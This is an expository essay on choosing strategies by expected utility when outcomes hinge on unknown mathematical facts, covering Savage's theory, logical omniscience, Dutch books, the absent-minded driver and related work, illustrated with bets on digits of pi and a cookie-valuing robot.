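# Choosing strategies by expected utility when the outcome depends on an unknown mathematical fact

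## Expected utility and the problem of unknown mathematical facts

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose between options whose results are uncertain. For each option, the chooser gives every possible result a number for how good it is, multiplies that number by the result's probability, and adds up the products. The chooser then takes the option with the highest total. The textbook cases concern the physical world, such as rain, a share price or a coin toss.

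Sometimes the outcome of a choice depends on an unknown mathematical fact. A person may have to bet on whether a very large number is prime, or on what a long calculation will output, before anyone has worked it out. The answer follows from definitions the person already accepts, not from chance, and enough thought would find it. Ordinary probability theory does not allow a probability strictly between 0 and 1 for such a fact, so the person cannot simply calculate expected utility as they would for any other gamble.

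### The same bet on a coin and on pi

Suppose a friend offers Ruth a bet on a fair coin. She pays $4 to play, and gets $10 back if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Decision theorists call the two ways the coin can land, which Ruth does not control, *states*. Her options, accepting or declining the bet, are her *acts*. Each act in each state leads to an *outcome*, a full description of what happens in every respect Ruth cares about. She cares only about money here, so each outcome is just the amount she gains or loses.

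| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | $6 richer | $4 poorer |
| Decline | no change | no change |

Savage (1972) set the theory up this way in *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954. In his theory, an act is a row of such a table, a rule that assigns one consequence to each state.

To choose, Ruth needs utilities and probabilities. Her *terminal utility* is the number U that she assigns to an outcome for its own sake, and for sums this small she may as well count one unit per dollar, which gives 6, −4 and 0. The coin is fair, so each state has probability 1/2. The *expected utility* of accepting is then

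½ × 6 + ½ × (−4) = 1,

while declining has expected utility 0. She should accept.

The act with the best possible outcome does not always have the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who faces a 60% chance of rain. Walking dry without an umbrella has a utility of 10, getting wet has 0, and carrying the umbrella has 5 in any weather. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is less than 5, so the walker should take it.

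Savage also counted the choice of a whole plan as a single decision, since a person can settle in advance what to do in each contingency. A plan of this kind, which fixes what the agent does for every input it might receive, is a *strategy*, written s. If o(s, φ) stands for the outcome of strategy s in state φ, the general formula is

EU(s) = Σ P(φ) × U(o(s, φ)),

where the sum runs over all the states φ.

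Now the friend proposes the same stakes on a remote decimal digit of pi, with an even digit in place of heads. Neither of them has worked the digit out. The digit serves as a *logical coin*, an unknown mathematical fact used in place of a coin toss. Only the table's column headings change. Half of the ten digits are even and Ruth has no reason to favour either parity, so she assigns "even" a probability of 1/2, gets an expected utility of 1 again, and accepts. Bloom and Demski, in *Logical Uncertainty*, similarly say that the googolth digit (number 10¹⁰⁰) intuitively has a 0.5 probability of being odd, even though logic already determines whether it is.

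Ruth is uncertain about both bets, but in different ways. Everything she knows about the coin is compatible with both heads and tails, so she can't work out the result by thinking and has to look. This is *empirical uncertainty*. With the digit, what she knows already rules out one of the answers, but she hasn't worked out which. This is *logical uncertainty*, which Bloom and Demski define as probabilistic uncertainty about the implications of one's beliefs. Savage's list of things a person might be uncertain about includes a possibly rotten egg, the noon temperature in Chicago and the complete decimal expansion of pi. He called the last "a little anomalous" because a person could in principle find it by logic alone.

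### Logical omniscience

In standard probability theory, an event is a set of states, and probabilities attach to events. The set of all states has probability 1. If two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. A provable mathematical statement is true in every state, because no consistent description of the world makes it false. It therefore corresponds to the set of all states, so it must have probability 1 and its negation must have probability 0. Two logically equivalent statements correspond to the same set of states, so they must have the same probability, however different they look.

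An agent that meets this standard knows every logical consequence of what it knows, an assumption called *logical omniscience*. Savage acknowledged that someone who believed the axioms of mathematics and everything that follows from them could recite the ten-thousandth digit of pi on demand and would have no use for studying mathematics. For Ruth, the assumption means that P(even) is either 1 or 0. The expected utility of accepting is therefore 6 if the digit is even and −4 if it is odd, never the 1 on which she based her decision. One of these values is correct, but she cannot tell which without knowing the digit.

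Savage handles a related kind of ignorance by adding states. In his running example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. If the cook does not know whether one bad egg spoils a six-egg omelette, Savage would add that question to the states, making four instead of two. This works because both answers to the question are consistent. Ruth could also list "the digit is even" and "the digit is odd" as two states, but only one of them is consistent, and the standard rules give the other no weight.

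Manfred (2014), in *Foundations of Probability*, illustrated the problem with a robot that values cookies and has to bet on the last digit of an enormous prime, whose position in the list of primes is a number far too large to write out. Such a prime must end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and a robot that cannot find the answer should apparently bet as if these were equally likely. But equivalent statements must have the same probability, and a wrong answer is equivalent to 0 = 1, so a robot that gives a wrong answer any positive probability must give 0 = 1 the same probability.

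The post begins a series on logical uncertainty, and a sum from later in the series shows where the guess breaks a rule. A calculator that can only add 1 finds 298 + 587 by starting at 298 and counting up 587 steps to 885. A reasoner can assign a probability to the equation at each step. It is certain that 298 = 298 and that 298 + 1 = 299. Each later equation follows from the one before by adding 1 to both sides, which keeps a true equation true. Each equation must therefore have the same probability as the last, so "298 + 587 = 885" has probability 1.

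A reasoner that gives this final line probability 0.5 must have lost some confidence along the way. Perhaps it is certain that 298 + 100 = 398 but only half sure that 298 + 101 = 399, or perhaps its confidence falls gradually over many steps. Either way, in at least one step it gives different probabilities to two equivalent statements, even though it accepts the rule that makes them equivalent.

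The breach can cost Ruth money because it exposes her to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that is certain to lose money for whoever accepts them. Suppose that A and B are mathematical statements and that A implies B, but Ruth has not noticed this. She gives each of them probability 1/2 and treats them as independent, so she gives "A and B" probability 1/4. She is therefore willing to sell, for $0.50, a ticket that pays $1 if A is false and, for $0.25, a ticket that pays $1 if A and B are both true. Someone who has noticed the implication buys both. If A is false, Ruth owes $1 on the first ticket. If A is true, B is also true, and she owes $1 on the second. She collected $0.75 for the two tickets, so she loses $0.25 in either case.

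A buyer with private information about the world could take Ruth's money with the same pair of tickets, and nobody would call Ruth irrational for losing it, so it is unclear whether her loss here shows anything worse than ordinary ignorance. The difference is that if A and B are empirical, A could be true and B false, and she would then keep the $0.75, whereas in the mathematical case this is impossible. But Ruth did not know that when she set her prices, and the two cases looked the same to her. How much the Dutch book counts against her depends on whether one judges an agent by what follows from its beliefs or by what it has worked out.

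### Savage's difficulty

Savage took the strict view in his book. A logical person, he wrote in a footnote, cannot be uncertain about decidable mathematical propositions, and he doubted for this reason that George Pólya's programme for a theory of the probability of conjectures could ever become fully formal. (He added that Bruno de Finetti, the other great advocate of personal probability, seemed more hopeful.)

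Savage returned to the matter in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), this time as an objection to his own theory. A person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi must compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, which would be a waste if the computation cost more than the prize. If Ruth could get the digit from an hour on a rented machine for $50, full compliance would require her to spend $50 on a bet that can win her at most $6. Savage wrote that some departures from the theory are "inevitable, and some even laudable".

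The natural repair is to treat thinking as another act, one that takes time and effort. Savage had considered this in the book and suspected that any formal attempt would lead to an endless regress, since deciding how long to think also takes thought. In 1967 he asked again whether the theory could allow for the effort of thinking or whether that would lead to paradox, "as I am inclined to believe but unable to demonstrate". *サヴェジ氏が指摘している個人的確率に関する幾つかの難点について* (園, 2001), a Japanese commentary on the paper, gives a version of this worry. Someone who tried to estimate the effort of finding the digit as exactly as the theory requires might have to carry out the computation itself, and would then know the digit before deciding whether to look for it. Rough estimates do not obviously have this problem, and people routinely use them to decide how long to think.

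The philosopher Ian Hacking answered Savage in the same year by dropping the assumption of logical omniscience. On his account, as 園 reports it, a statement is possible for a person as long as she does not know it to be false. She can know p, know that p implies q, and know how to draw the inference, yet not know q because she has never drawn it. Ruth's 1/2 is defensible on this account, but the account does not explain why the number should be 1/2 rather than 0.9.

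### What Savage's theorem assumes

The main reason for Ruth to use expected utility in mathematics, rather than bet by instinct, is the theorem at the centre of Savage's book. If an agent's preferences among acts satisfy Savage's seven postulates, none of which mentions probability, then the agent chooses as if it had a probability for every event and a utility for every outcome, and preferred whichever act had the higher expected utility.

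Most of the postulates are easy to state. The agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences contain no cycles. If two acts give the same result in some states, that result does not affect the choice between them. Savage motivated this with the example of a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republican candidate would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrat would win. He can therefore buy it without waiting for the vote. How much the agent values an outcome does not depend on the state in which it occurs, and which of two events the agent would rather bet on does not depend on the size of the prize.

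The postulates rely on a picture of acts and states that matters just as much as they do. An act and a state together fix the outcome. The agent must also have preferences about a huge range of imaginary acts, including *constant acts*, which give the same outcome in every state. For Ruth, one of these would leave her $6 richer whatever the digit. *A Note on States and Acts* objects that some constant acts assign to a state a consequence that the state rules out. This problem looks fixable, since Gaifman and Liu (2018) showed that two constant acts between which the agent is not indifferent are enough if one needs utilities only for finite gambles.

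The assumption that states do not depend on acts is harder to drop. In *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability*, Savage wrote that in his usage acts are "without influence on events", and he granted that critics had seriously challenged this usage, perhaps with good reason. *States and Eventualities* makes the related point that a state in Savage's sense is implicitly independent of the process of observing the agent's preferences. The formula for expected utility relies on the assumption by using the same P(φ) for every strategy. A rival formula uses the probability of each state given the act, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy the two agree when acts fix outcomes and are probabilistically independent of states.

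Manfred argued that Savage's theorem covers the cookie robot because the robot has preferences and its reward depends on the mathematics. Manfred concluded that the robot should assign mathematical statements numbers that behave like probabilities. Wei Dai, another writer on decision theory, replied in a comment on Manfred's post that this claimed too much for the theorem. Dai said that one has to examine the axioms in detail to tell whether they apply, and that they do not apply where a state depends on the act. Dai's example was a driver who cannot tell two junctions apart. Whether the driver is at the second junction depends on what the driver did at the first, so "being at the second junction" is not a state in Savage's sense. Dai concluded only that the argument for probabilities was too quick, not that they are wrong for mathematics.

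Ruth's bet passes Dai's test, since nothing she does will change a digit of pi. A fact about what her own way of deciding will produce might not pass. Her bet does not satisfy logical omniscience, but the theorem's mathematics does not require every state to be really possible, so she can still treat "even" and "odd" as her two states and get a probability for each. However, her probabilities may not respect logical connections she hasn't noticed yet, and she will have to revise them when she does.

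To choose a strategy, the agent states its terminal utilities, lists its strategies, and fills in the outcome table, with one column for each answer to the mathematical question. It then finds a probability for each answer, calculates each strategy's expected utility, and considers whether further computation would be worthwhile. The simple expected-utility sum is valid only if the choice and the mathematical fact are independent, so the agent has to check this before acting on the result.

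## Stating utilities over outcomes and listing the strategies

The agent has to know what each option would lead to under each possible answer before it can use probabilities. *Logical uncertainty, kind of. A proposal, at least* describes, for example, a game in which a robot that likes cookies has 10 seconds to pick a digit, and it gets a cookie if the trillionth prime number ends in that digit. The robot can't work out the prime in that time.

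### The outcome table

The prime must end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, so the mathematical question has four possible answers. Each answer gets a column, and each thing the robot could do gets a row.

| | Ends in 1 | Ends in 3 | Ends in 7 | Ends in 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say 1 | cookie | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| Say 3 | nothing | cookie | nothing | nothing |
| Say 7 | nothing | nothing | cookie | nothing |
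| Say 9 | nothing | nothing | nothing | cookie |
| Stay silent | nothing | nothing | nothing | nothing |

This is an *outcome table*. The entry in the row for strategy s and the column for answer φ is the outcome o(s, φ), so o(say 3, ends in 3) is a cookie. The robot then gives each outcome a terminal utility, say U(cookie) = 1 and U(nothing) = 0. U applies only to outcomes, so the robot cares about the prime's last digit only because it can affect whether the robot gets a cookie.

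Even without probabilities, the robot can conclude that saying 3 is better than silence as long as it thinks the prime might end in 3, because saying 3 does at least as well in every column and better in one. It needs probabilities to compare the four guesses with each other. If each ending has probability 1/4, every guess has an expected utility of 1/4.

If a friend offers to tell the robot the digit before time runs out, the table gains a row, "listen, then say the digit", with a cookie in all four columns and a utility of 1. Knowing the digit is therefore worth 3/4 of a cookie. Outside the game, the digit wouldn't affect any entry, so knowing it would be worth nothing. The values of knowing the answer and of guessing right both follow from U and o(s, φ), so the robot needs no separate utility for either.

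### Two errors in filling in the table

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* distinguishes the *intrinsic* utility of outcomes, which settle everything the agent cares about, from the utility that other propositions derive from those outcomes. A robot that has bet on a digit of pi being even has reason to hope that it is, just as someone who has bet on a horse has reason to hope that it wins, but in both cases the utility derives from the outcome of the bet. It is easy to mistake a derived utility for an intrinsic one and add it to the table.

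Suppose the robot can pay 6 cookies for a ticket that returns 10 if a remote digit of pi is even. If it buys the ticket, it ends up 4 cookies ahead when the digit is even and 6 behind when it is odd. Because an even digit would be good news for a ticket holder, the robot's programmer adds 4 to the value of holding the ticket when the digit is even.

| | Even | Odd | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
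| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy, counting cookies only | 4 | −6 | −1 |
| Buy, with 4 added for "even" | 8 | −6 | 1 |

With the addition, the robot buys a ticket that loses it one cookie on average. The robot valued an even digit only because of the 4 cookies, which were already in the table.

The error does no harm if the programmer adds 4 to the whole "even" column, including the row for declining. Both rows then gain 2, and declining is still ahead by 1. This works only if "even" has the same probability whichever row the robot picks. If the probability varied with the choice, the robot would favour strategies under which an even digit was more probable, including ones that brought it no cookies.

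The opposite error is to leave out something the agent cares about. The textbook retells an example from the economist Mark Machina. A mother has one treat and two children, Abbie and Ben. She slightly prefers giving it to Ben, but she would rather toss a coin than choose either child herself. The same problem arises with a logical coin, provided she regards a digit that nobody has worked out as a fair way to decide.

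| | Even | Odd |
|---|---|---|
| Give it to Abbie | Abbie has it | Abbie has it |
| Give it to Ben | Ben has it | Ben has it |
| Let the digit decide | Abbie has it | Ben has it |

No utilities for these entries fit her preferences. If "Abbie has it" is worth 4 and "Ben has it" is worth 5, the last row is worth 4.5, and an average of two numbers can never be higher than both. She cares about fairness, which the table leaves out, so her preferences aren't irrational. The entries in the last row should be "Abbie has it after a fair draw" and "Ben has it after a fair draw". If the fair draw adds 3 to each, the row is worth 7.5 and she should let the digit decide.

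If we can describe outcomes as fully as we like, we can make any behaviour maximise expected utility, so the principle rules out nothing unless we also assume something about what the agent wants. The standard way of measuring utility also fails. In John von Neumann's method, an agent compares outcomes with lotteries over other outcomes. But a lottery between "Abbie has it without a draw" and "Ben has it without a draw" is impossible, because the lottery would itself be a draw. According to the textbook, Savage's theory has a similar problem, since it requires outcomes to be logically independent of states. These problems matter most to an observer who has to infer utilities from choices, and less to a programmer who has built a robot to value cookies and so already knows which utilities to write in the table.

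Some agents care about mathematics for its own sake. A mathematician who has worked on a conjecture for ten years may want it to be true, whatever she stands to win or lose. Each outcome must then include whether the conjecture is true. Suppose she values its truth at 20, counts one unit per dollar, and considers a bet that makes her $6 richer if the conjecture is true and $4 poorer if it is false. Accepting gives her 26 if it is true and −4 if it is false, while declining gives her 20 or 0. She gets the 20 from a true conjecture whether or not she bets, so if her choice has no bearing on the conjecture, she should take the same bets as someone who doesn't care whether it is true.

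Her bets change if the conjecture affects how much she values other things. For example, a good dinner might be worth 5 to her if the conjecture is true, but 10 if it is false and she needs cheering up. If she thinks the conjecture is equally likely to be true or false, a dinner voucher valid only if it is true is worth 2.5 to her, and one valid only if it is false is worth 5. So she should prefer to bet against her own conjecture, as a kind of insurance.

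### Why the rows are strategies

In the cookie game, most rows are single moves, such as "say 3". A single move is enough when the agent acts once, on what it knows now. "Listen, then say the digit" is more than a single move, because what the robot says depends on what it hears. In general, each row must be a complete strategy, or the row and column together will not determine an outcome.

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, gave an example in which this makes a large difference. A driver sits in a bar, planning his trip home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area, with a payoff of 0. The second leads home, with a payoff of 4. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, with a payoff of 1. The driver is absent-minded, so when he reaches an exit he can't tell whether it is the first or the second,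 and he knows this in advance.

He would like to continue at the first intersection and exit at the second, but this is not one of his strategies. He receives the same input at both intersections, so his plan must give the same instruction at both. He gets 0 if he always exits and 1 if he always continues.

He can do better by leaving the decision to chance at each intersection. Suppose he continues with probability p. He takes the first exit with probability 1 − p and gets 0. He gets home with probability p(1 − p), and reaches the motel with probability p². The strategy is therefore worth

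4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

Tossing a coin (p = 1/2) gives 1.25. The slope of the curve, 4 − 6p, is zero at p = 2/3, where the value reaches its maximum of 4/3.

The driver could carry out this plan by rolling a die at each intersection and exiting on a 1 or 2. The columns of his outcome table are then the results the die would give.

| | First roll 1–2 | First roll 3–6, second 1–2 | Both rolls 3–6 |
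|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/3 | 2/9 | 4/9 |
| Always exit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always continue | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exit on 1 or 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

The die helps the driver only because he rolls it afresh at each intersection, so a digit of pi would not work in its place. If he planned to exit whenever the googolth digit was even, he would do the same thing at both intersections, so he would get 0 or 1 and never reach home. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that choosing among plans at random at the outset never does better than the best of those plans.

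He can go wrong if he reopens the question on the road, with moves as his rows and the two intersections as his columns, because the probability of being at each intersection depends on his plan. Suppose he has no die and plans to continue. He will pass both intersections, so when he reaches one he gives each a probability of 1/2. Exiting now seems to be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, which is better than the motel. But if he always exits, he never reaches the second intersection, so he must be at the first, where exiting is worth 0.

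Because of this dependence, Wei Dai objected that "being at the second intersection" is not a state in Savage's sense, a point Dai took from Piccione and Rubinstein. Manfred responded that Savage's theorem might still apply to strategies, as long as their outcomes vary only with external possibilities. The table with the die meets this condition, since the driver's plan does not affect how the die lands.

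The die does not remove the conflict on the road. Under the best plan, the driver reaches the second intersection two-thirds as often as the first, so he assigns probability 0.6 to being at the first. If he holds this probability fixed, the best rule from here on is to continue with probability 1/3, but that rule is worth only 1 from the bar. The only rule he would never want to revise is to exit with probability 5/9, which is worth about 1.19 from the bar.

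Even the probability of being at the first intersection is in dispute. For a driver who tosses a coin at each intersection, Piccione and Rubinstein get 2/3 if they count how often he visits each one, and 3/4 if they take the probability of each complete trip and split it equally among the intersections on that trip. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) also presents two rules for forming such beliefs, and both need the player's strategy as an input.

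Several economists replied that the original plan still holds if one describes the driver's position correctly. Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry argued in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the considerations in the bar and on the road differ but do not conflict. On their view, the driver controls only his present action and must take his behaviour at the other intersection as given. If he is at the first intersection with probability 0.6, exiting has an expected payoff of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing has an expected payoff of 0.6 × (⅓ × 4 + ⅔ × 1) + 0.4 × 1, which is also 1.6, so he has no reason to change the plan.

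In their response, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein asked why a driver who changes his mind now should not treat that as evidence about what he will do in identical circumstances later. They did not claim to have resolved the question, but they had already called committing to the plan that is best in advance "obviously the normative rule of behavior". An agent that lists strategies as its rows finds this plan without having to work out how likely it is to be at either intersection.

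### Utilities on outcomes or on propositions

Savage's method requires a list of complete outcomes. In the 1960s Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey developed an alternative that assigns utility to propositions of any kind, however unspecific. The utility of a proposition A is an average over the ways in which it could be true,

U(A) = Σ U(A and S) × P(S given A),

where the propositions S cover all the possibilities without overlapping. If Ruth holds a ticket that makes her $6 richer on an even digit and $4 poorer on an odd one, then "even" has utility 6, "odd" has utility −4, and "even or odd" has utility 1. The last of these behaves much like a lottery between the other two. It also avoids the mother's impossible lottery, because "A or B" is consistent whenever A and B are.

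Demski has used this framework to argue that a rational agent does not need a utility function over worlds. Demski rejects the view that U is a computable function of complete worlds described in terms of basic physics. An agent's preferences are about things it has concepts for, such as people or tables, and it shouldn't have to redefine what it wants when it learns about quarks. It may also never have a complete world to evaluate, since it can always think of further detail to add.

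Demski also argues that U can be uncomputable even when the preference it represents is simple to state. Suppose an agent can press a button on any day in an endless series. It gets 10 if it ever presses the button and −10 if it never does. A complete world is then an infinite string of digits, with a 1 on the day of the press and 0 everywhere else. To compute U, a program has to read the string until it finds a 1. If the agent never presses the button, the program runs for ever, because no finite number of zeros rules out a 1 later on.

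The agent can still have an expected utility. Suppose it gives probability 1/2 to never pressing, 1/4 to pressing on the first day, 1/8 to pressing on the second day, and so on. Its expected utility starts at 0. After one day without a press, the probability that it will ever press is 1/3 and its expected utility is about −3.3. After three days without a press, the probability is 1/9 and the expected utility is about −7.8. The agent can keep updating without evaluating any infinite string. Demski would go further and replace U with expectations that the agent revises as it reasons and that nobody can easily exploit.

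A critic replied that one can keep the utility function U by applying it to the world as the agent's own concepts describe it. Physics then provides a more detailed model of how the things the agent values behave. The critic accepted that agents should not have to define their preferences over quarks, but thought that Jeffrey and Bolker offered at best a hint of a solution.

To make the point about computation, the critic kept the button but changed the probabilities. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random and presses the button when the program halts, if it ever does. We can compute the probability of anything that might happen with the button over a finite number of days. But the probability that the button is ever pressed is the probability that a random program halts, known as Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute. So moving from worlds to expectations does not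 always make a preference easier to work with.

The critic also doubted that such preferences were worth accommodating, since they can leave an agent with no best strategy. If the agent gained a little from each day of delay, pressing a day later would always be better, but never pressing would be the worst outcome. Demski answered that the aim was to avoid excluding preferences that humans might have, and that an agent could settle for keeping its losses within some bound.

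The dispute has little effect on bets like the robot's, where the table has a handful of entries and U is trivial to compute. The two approaches also rank the robot's strategies the same way. The utility of the proposition "I follow s" is the expected utility given by the rival formula, which uses P(φ given s). That formula agrees with Savage's as long as the choice and the digit are independent.

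Assigning utilities to propositions instead of outcomes also does not, by itself, help with unknown mathematics. The propositions still obey ordinary logic, so a false statement about a digit of pi has probability 0, and the formula for its utility would require dividing by zero.

### Two descriptions of one outcome

Whichever approach it takes, an agent with limited time may not notice that two entries in its table describe the same outcome. A robot that has not added 298 and 587 could list "885 cookies" and "298 + 587 cookies" as different outcomes and give them different utilities. U is meant to apply to outcomes, but the robot can only work with descriptions of them.

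People make a similar mistake. *Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2021) discusses an experiment on choosing a treatment for lung cancer. One group read how many patients out of 100 would survive. With surgery, 90 live through the post-operative period and 34 are alive after five years. With radiation, all 100 live through the treatment and 22 are alive after five years. The other group read the same figures as deaths, for example that 10 patients die in the post-operative period after surgery and none die during radiation. In the first group, 18% preferred radiation, compared with 44% in the second.

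Blume and colleagues deal with this by starting from the agent's preferences among simple programs of the form "if t then do a, else do b", where t is a sentence, rather than from states and outcomes. If these preferences meet certain consistency conditions, one can construct states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities for which the agent maximises expected utility. The states reflect the distinctions the agent makes, so "90 live" and "10 die" can be true in different states for an agent that has not connected them. An agent that accepts the two as equivalent must treat programs that differ only in this wording as equally good.

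The same method covers failures of logic. One program might pay out if "(t₁ and t₂) or t₃", and another if "not ((not t₁ and not t₃) or (not t₂ and not t₃))". The two conditions are logically equivalent, but few people would see this at a glance. Blume and colleagues allow states in which one condition holds and the other does not, and their theorems still hold. This gives a formal basis for a table in which some columns represent logically impossible states, though it doesn't settle how much an agent should care about what happens in those states.

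Bjorndahl and Halpern (2021), in *Language-based Decisions*, extended the approach to acts, describing each act by what the agent makes true. Their example is a law that every citizen must receive at least $15 for each hour of work. People may react differently to a law that every business owner must pay at least $15 an hour, even if the two requirements are equivalent. These descriptions also leave much unspecified, such as whether businesses will close, so Bjorndahl and Halpern infer from the agent's preferences which result the agent has in mind. *Sequential Language-based Decisions* (2023) extends their work from single steps to sequences of actions, which are closer to full strategies.

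These theorems show that a confused agent can consistently maximise expected utility by its own judgment, but not that it will do well. If the robot values "885 cookies" above "298 + 587 cookies", someone who can add could charge it a cookie to swap the second for the first, leaving it with 884. An agent that cares about cookies should therefore give two descriptions the same utility as soon as it finds they are equivalent. It can't expect to find every such case. Blume and colleagues note that even checking whether a sentence is consistent with what the agent accepts is NP-complete, which means nobody knows an efficient general method for it.

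## Calculating expected utility when the choice cannot affect the fact

With its outcome table complete, the agent needs only probabilities to calculate. In the most general version of the calculation, they can differ from row to row:

EU(s) = Σ P(φ given s) × U(o(s, φ)).

Here P(φ given s) is the probability of answer φ if the agent follows strategy s. An ordinary example from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows why the rows may need different probabilities. A student is deciding whether to study for an exam, and her utilities are as follows.

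| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 |

Not studying is better by 4 if she passes and by 6 if she fails, so she would never study if she used the same probability of passing for both choices. But she is 90% confident of passing if she studies and only 20% confident if she doesn't. Studying therefore has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, while not studying has an expected utility of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

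### The step that uses independence

A remote digit of pi differs from an exam result because Ruth's decision to bet doesn't change the digit and tells her nothing about it. P(even given accept) and P(even given decline) are both just P(even). Whenever P(φ given s) = P(φ) for every answer and every strategy, the agent can replace one with the other and get

EU(s) = Σ P(φ) × U(o(s, φ)).

This replacement is the only step that uses independence. It fails for some mathematical facts, such as what the agent's own program will output.

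Philosophers disagree about which probabilities to use when a choice is evidence for something it does not cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, David Lewis proposed averaging over hypotheses about how the agent's acts affect the things it cares about. Each hypothesis has the same probability whatever the agent does. Ruth doesn't have to take a side, because for a digit of pi Lewis's method and the general formula above both reduce to the simple formula.

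The simple formula needs far fewer probabilities. The cookie game had five strategies and four possible last digits, so the general formula would need 20 probabilities, one for each cell. The simple formula needs four. It also lets the agent compare two strategies s and t column by column, since

EU(s) − EU(t) = Σ P(φ) × [U(o(s, φ)) − U(o(t, φ))].

If s is at least as good as t in every column, s cannot have a lower expected utility than t. Ruth can rely on this reasoning, although the student could not.

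### The threshold probability

Suppose that s is the better strategy if φ is true and t is the better one if φ is false. Let G be how much better s is than t when φ is true, and L how much worse it is when φ is false. If p is the probability of φ, then

EU(s) − EU(t) = pG − (1 − p)L.

The two strategies tie when this is zero, which happens at the threshold probability

p* = L / (L + G).

The agent should choose s when the probability is above the threshold and t when it is below. Ruth gains $6 by accepting if the digit is even and loses $4 if it is odd, so her threshold is 4 / (4 + 6) = 0.4. *Reasoning, Metareasoning, and Mathematical Truth* (Horvitz and Klein, 1995) gives the same formula for a program that has to act before it finishes a proof, with "fight" and "flight" as its two options.

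The agent therefore only needs to know whether the probability is above or below the threshold. Ruth should accept whether she thinks the probability of "even" is 0.45, 0.5 or 0.9. In an experiment by Horvitz and Klein, a theorem prover had searched 40% of the possibilities without finding a counterexample, which gave a probability of 0.68 that the conclusion followed from the premises. With a better search order, the same amount of searching gave 0.84. An agent with Ruth's threshold would make the same choice in both cases, and the choice would differ only if the threshold lay between 0.68 and 0.84.

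Mistakes close to the threshold also lose little expected utility, because the difference in expected utility between s and t equals (p − p*) × (L + G). Suppose careful thought would have led Ruth to a probability of 0.38, but she hastily settled on 0.42. She then accepts a bet she should have declined, at an expected cost of 0.02 × $10 = 20 cents.

With more than two strategies, there can be several thresholds. Suppose a bookmaker sells $6 tickets on "even" and on "odd", each paying $10 if correct. If Ruth's probability of "even" is p, her expected profit in dollars is 10p − 6 from an "even" ticket and 4 − 10p from an "odd" ticket. She should buy an "even" ticket if p is above 0.6, an "odd" ticket if p is below 0.4, and neither in between. She doesn't need an exact value of p to decline both, as long as she is sure it is between 0.4 and 0.6.

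### A binary digit of pi against a sure payoff

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent with two options. One pays the value of the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of pi. The other pays 0.6 for certain. If the agent cannot predict the digit, it assigns probability 0.5 to 0 and 0.5 to 1.

| | Digit is 1 | Digit is 0 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
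| Bet on the digit | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Take the sure payoff | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The agent should take the 0.6. It would need to be more than 60% confident that the digit was 1 before betting on it. If the digit is 1, the agent gets 0.4 less than it could have, but it had no feasible way to find this out.

Oesterheld and colleagues hold that no theory can tell an agent what odds to accept on one particular conjecture, so they do not claim that 0.5 is the only rational probability for a single digit. They show what an agent must learn to do over an endless series of choices. In round t, the agent chooses between the value of the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of pi and a sure payoff, which varies from round to round.

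In each round, the agent estimates how much it will earn. In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its actual earnings on average. It must also fairly test any easily computed rule that keeps predicting higher earnings than the agent's own estimate. It can go on rejecting such a rule only if it keeps testing the rule and the results fall further and further short of the rule's predictions.

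One such rule is to take the sure payoff and expect exactly that amount. Following this rule always earns the expected amount, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least as high as the sure payoff. Another rule is to bet on the digit and expect 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, these bets pay 0.5 on average, which is enough to meet that expectation. The same is true for 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. The agent's estimate must therefore approach at least the higher of 0.5 and the sure payoff, and its average earnings must match its estimate. To earn that much, the agent must bet on the digit when the sure payoff is below 0.5 and take the sure payoff when it is above 0.5, with exceptions that become vanishingly rare.

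The expected-utility formula gives the same policy. If the sure payoffs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that always bets on the digit earns 0.5 per round, and so does one that always takes the sure payoff. An agent that switches at the threshold earns 0.625.

The argument assumes that the digits are unpredictable to an agent with limited computing power. They appear to be, but Oesterheld and colleagues knew of no proof that guessing the nth digit better than chance takes a number of steps at least proportional to n. The result also covers only the long run, so an agent that meets both conditions could still bet badly for a long time at first.

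### The last digit of a vast prime

Suppose a seller offers Manfred's robot a ticket on the last digit of its enormous prime. The ticket costs one cookie and pays five if the digit is 7. The other three possible digits lead to the same outcome, so the robot can combine them into one column.

| | Ends in 7 | Ends in 1, 3 or 9 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/4 | 3/4 | |
| Buy | 4 | −1 | 0.25 |
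| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Buying has an expected value of ¼ × 4 + ¾ × (−1) = 0.25 cookies, so the robot should buy. It should buy whenever its probability of winning is above 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2, so it should still buy if it suspects that 7 is slightly less common than the other digits.

If the seller offers the same ticket on each of the four digits, the robot can buy all of them for four cookies and be certain of getting five back. The gain of one cookie is four times the expected gain of 0.25 per ticket, but the robot doesn't need probabilities to see that this deal is good.

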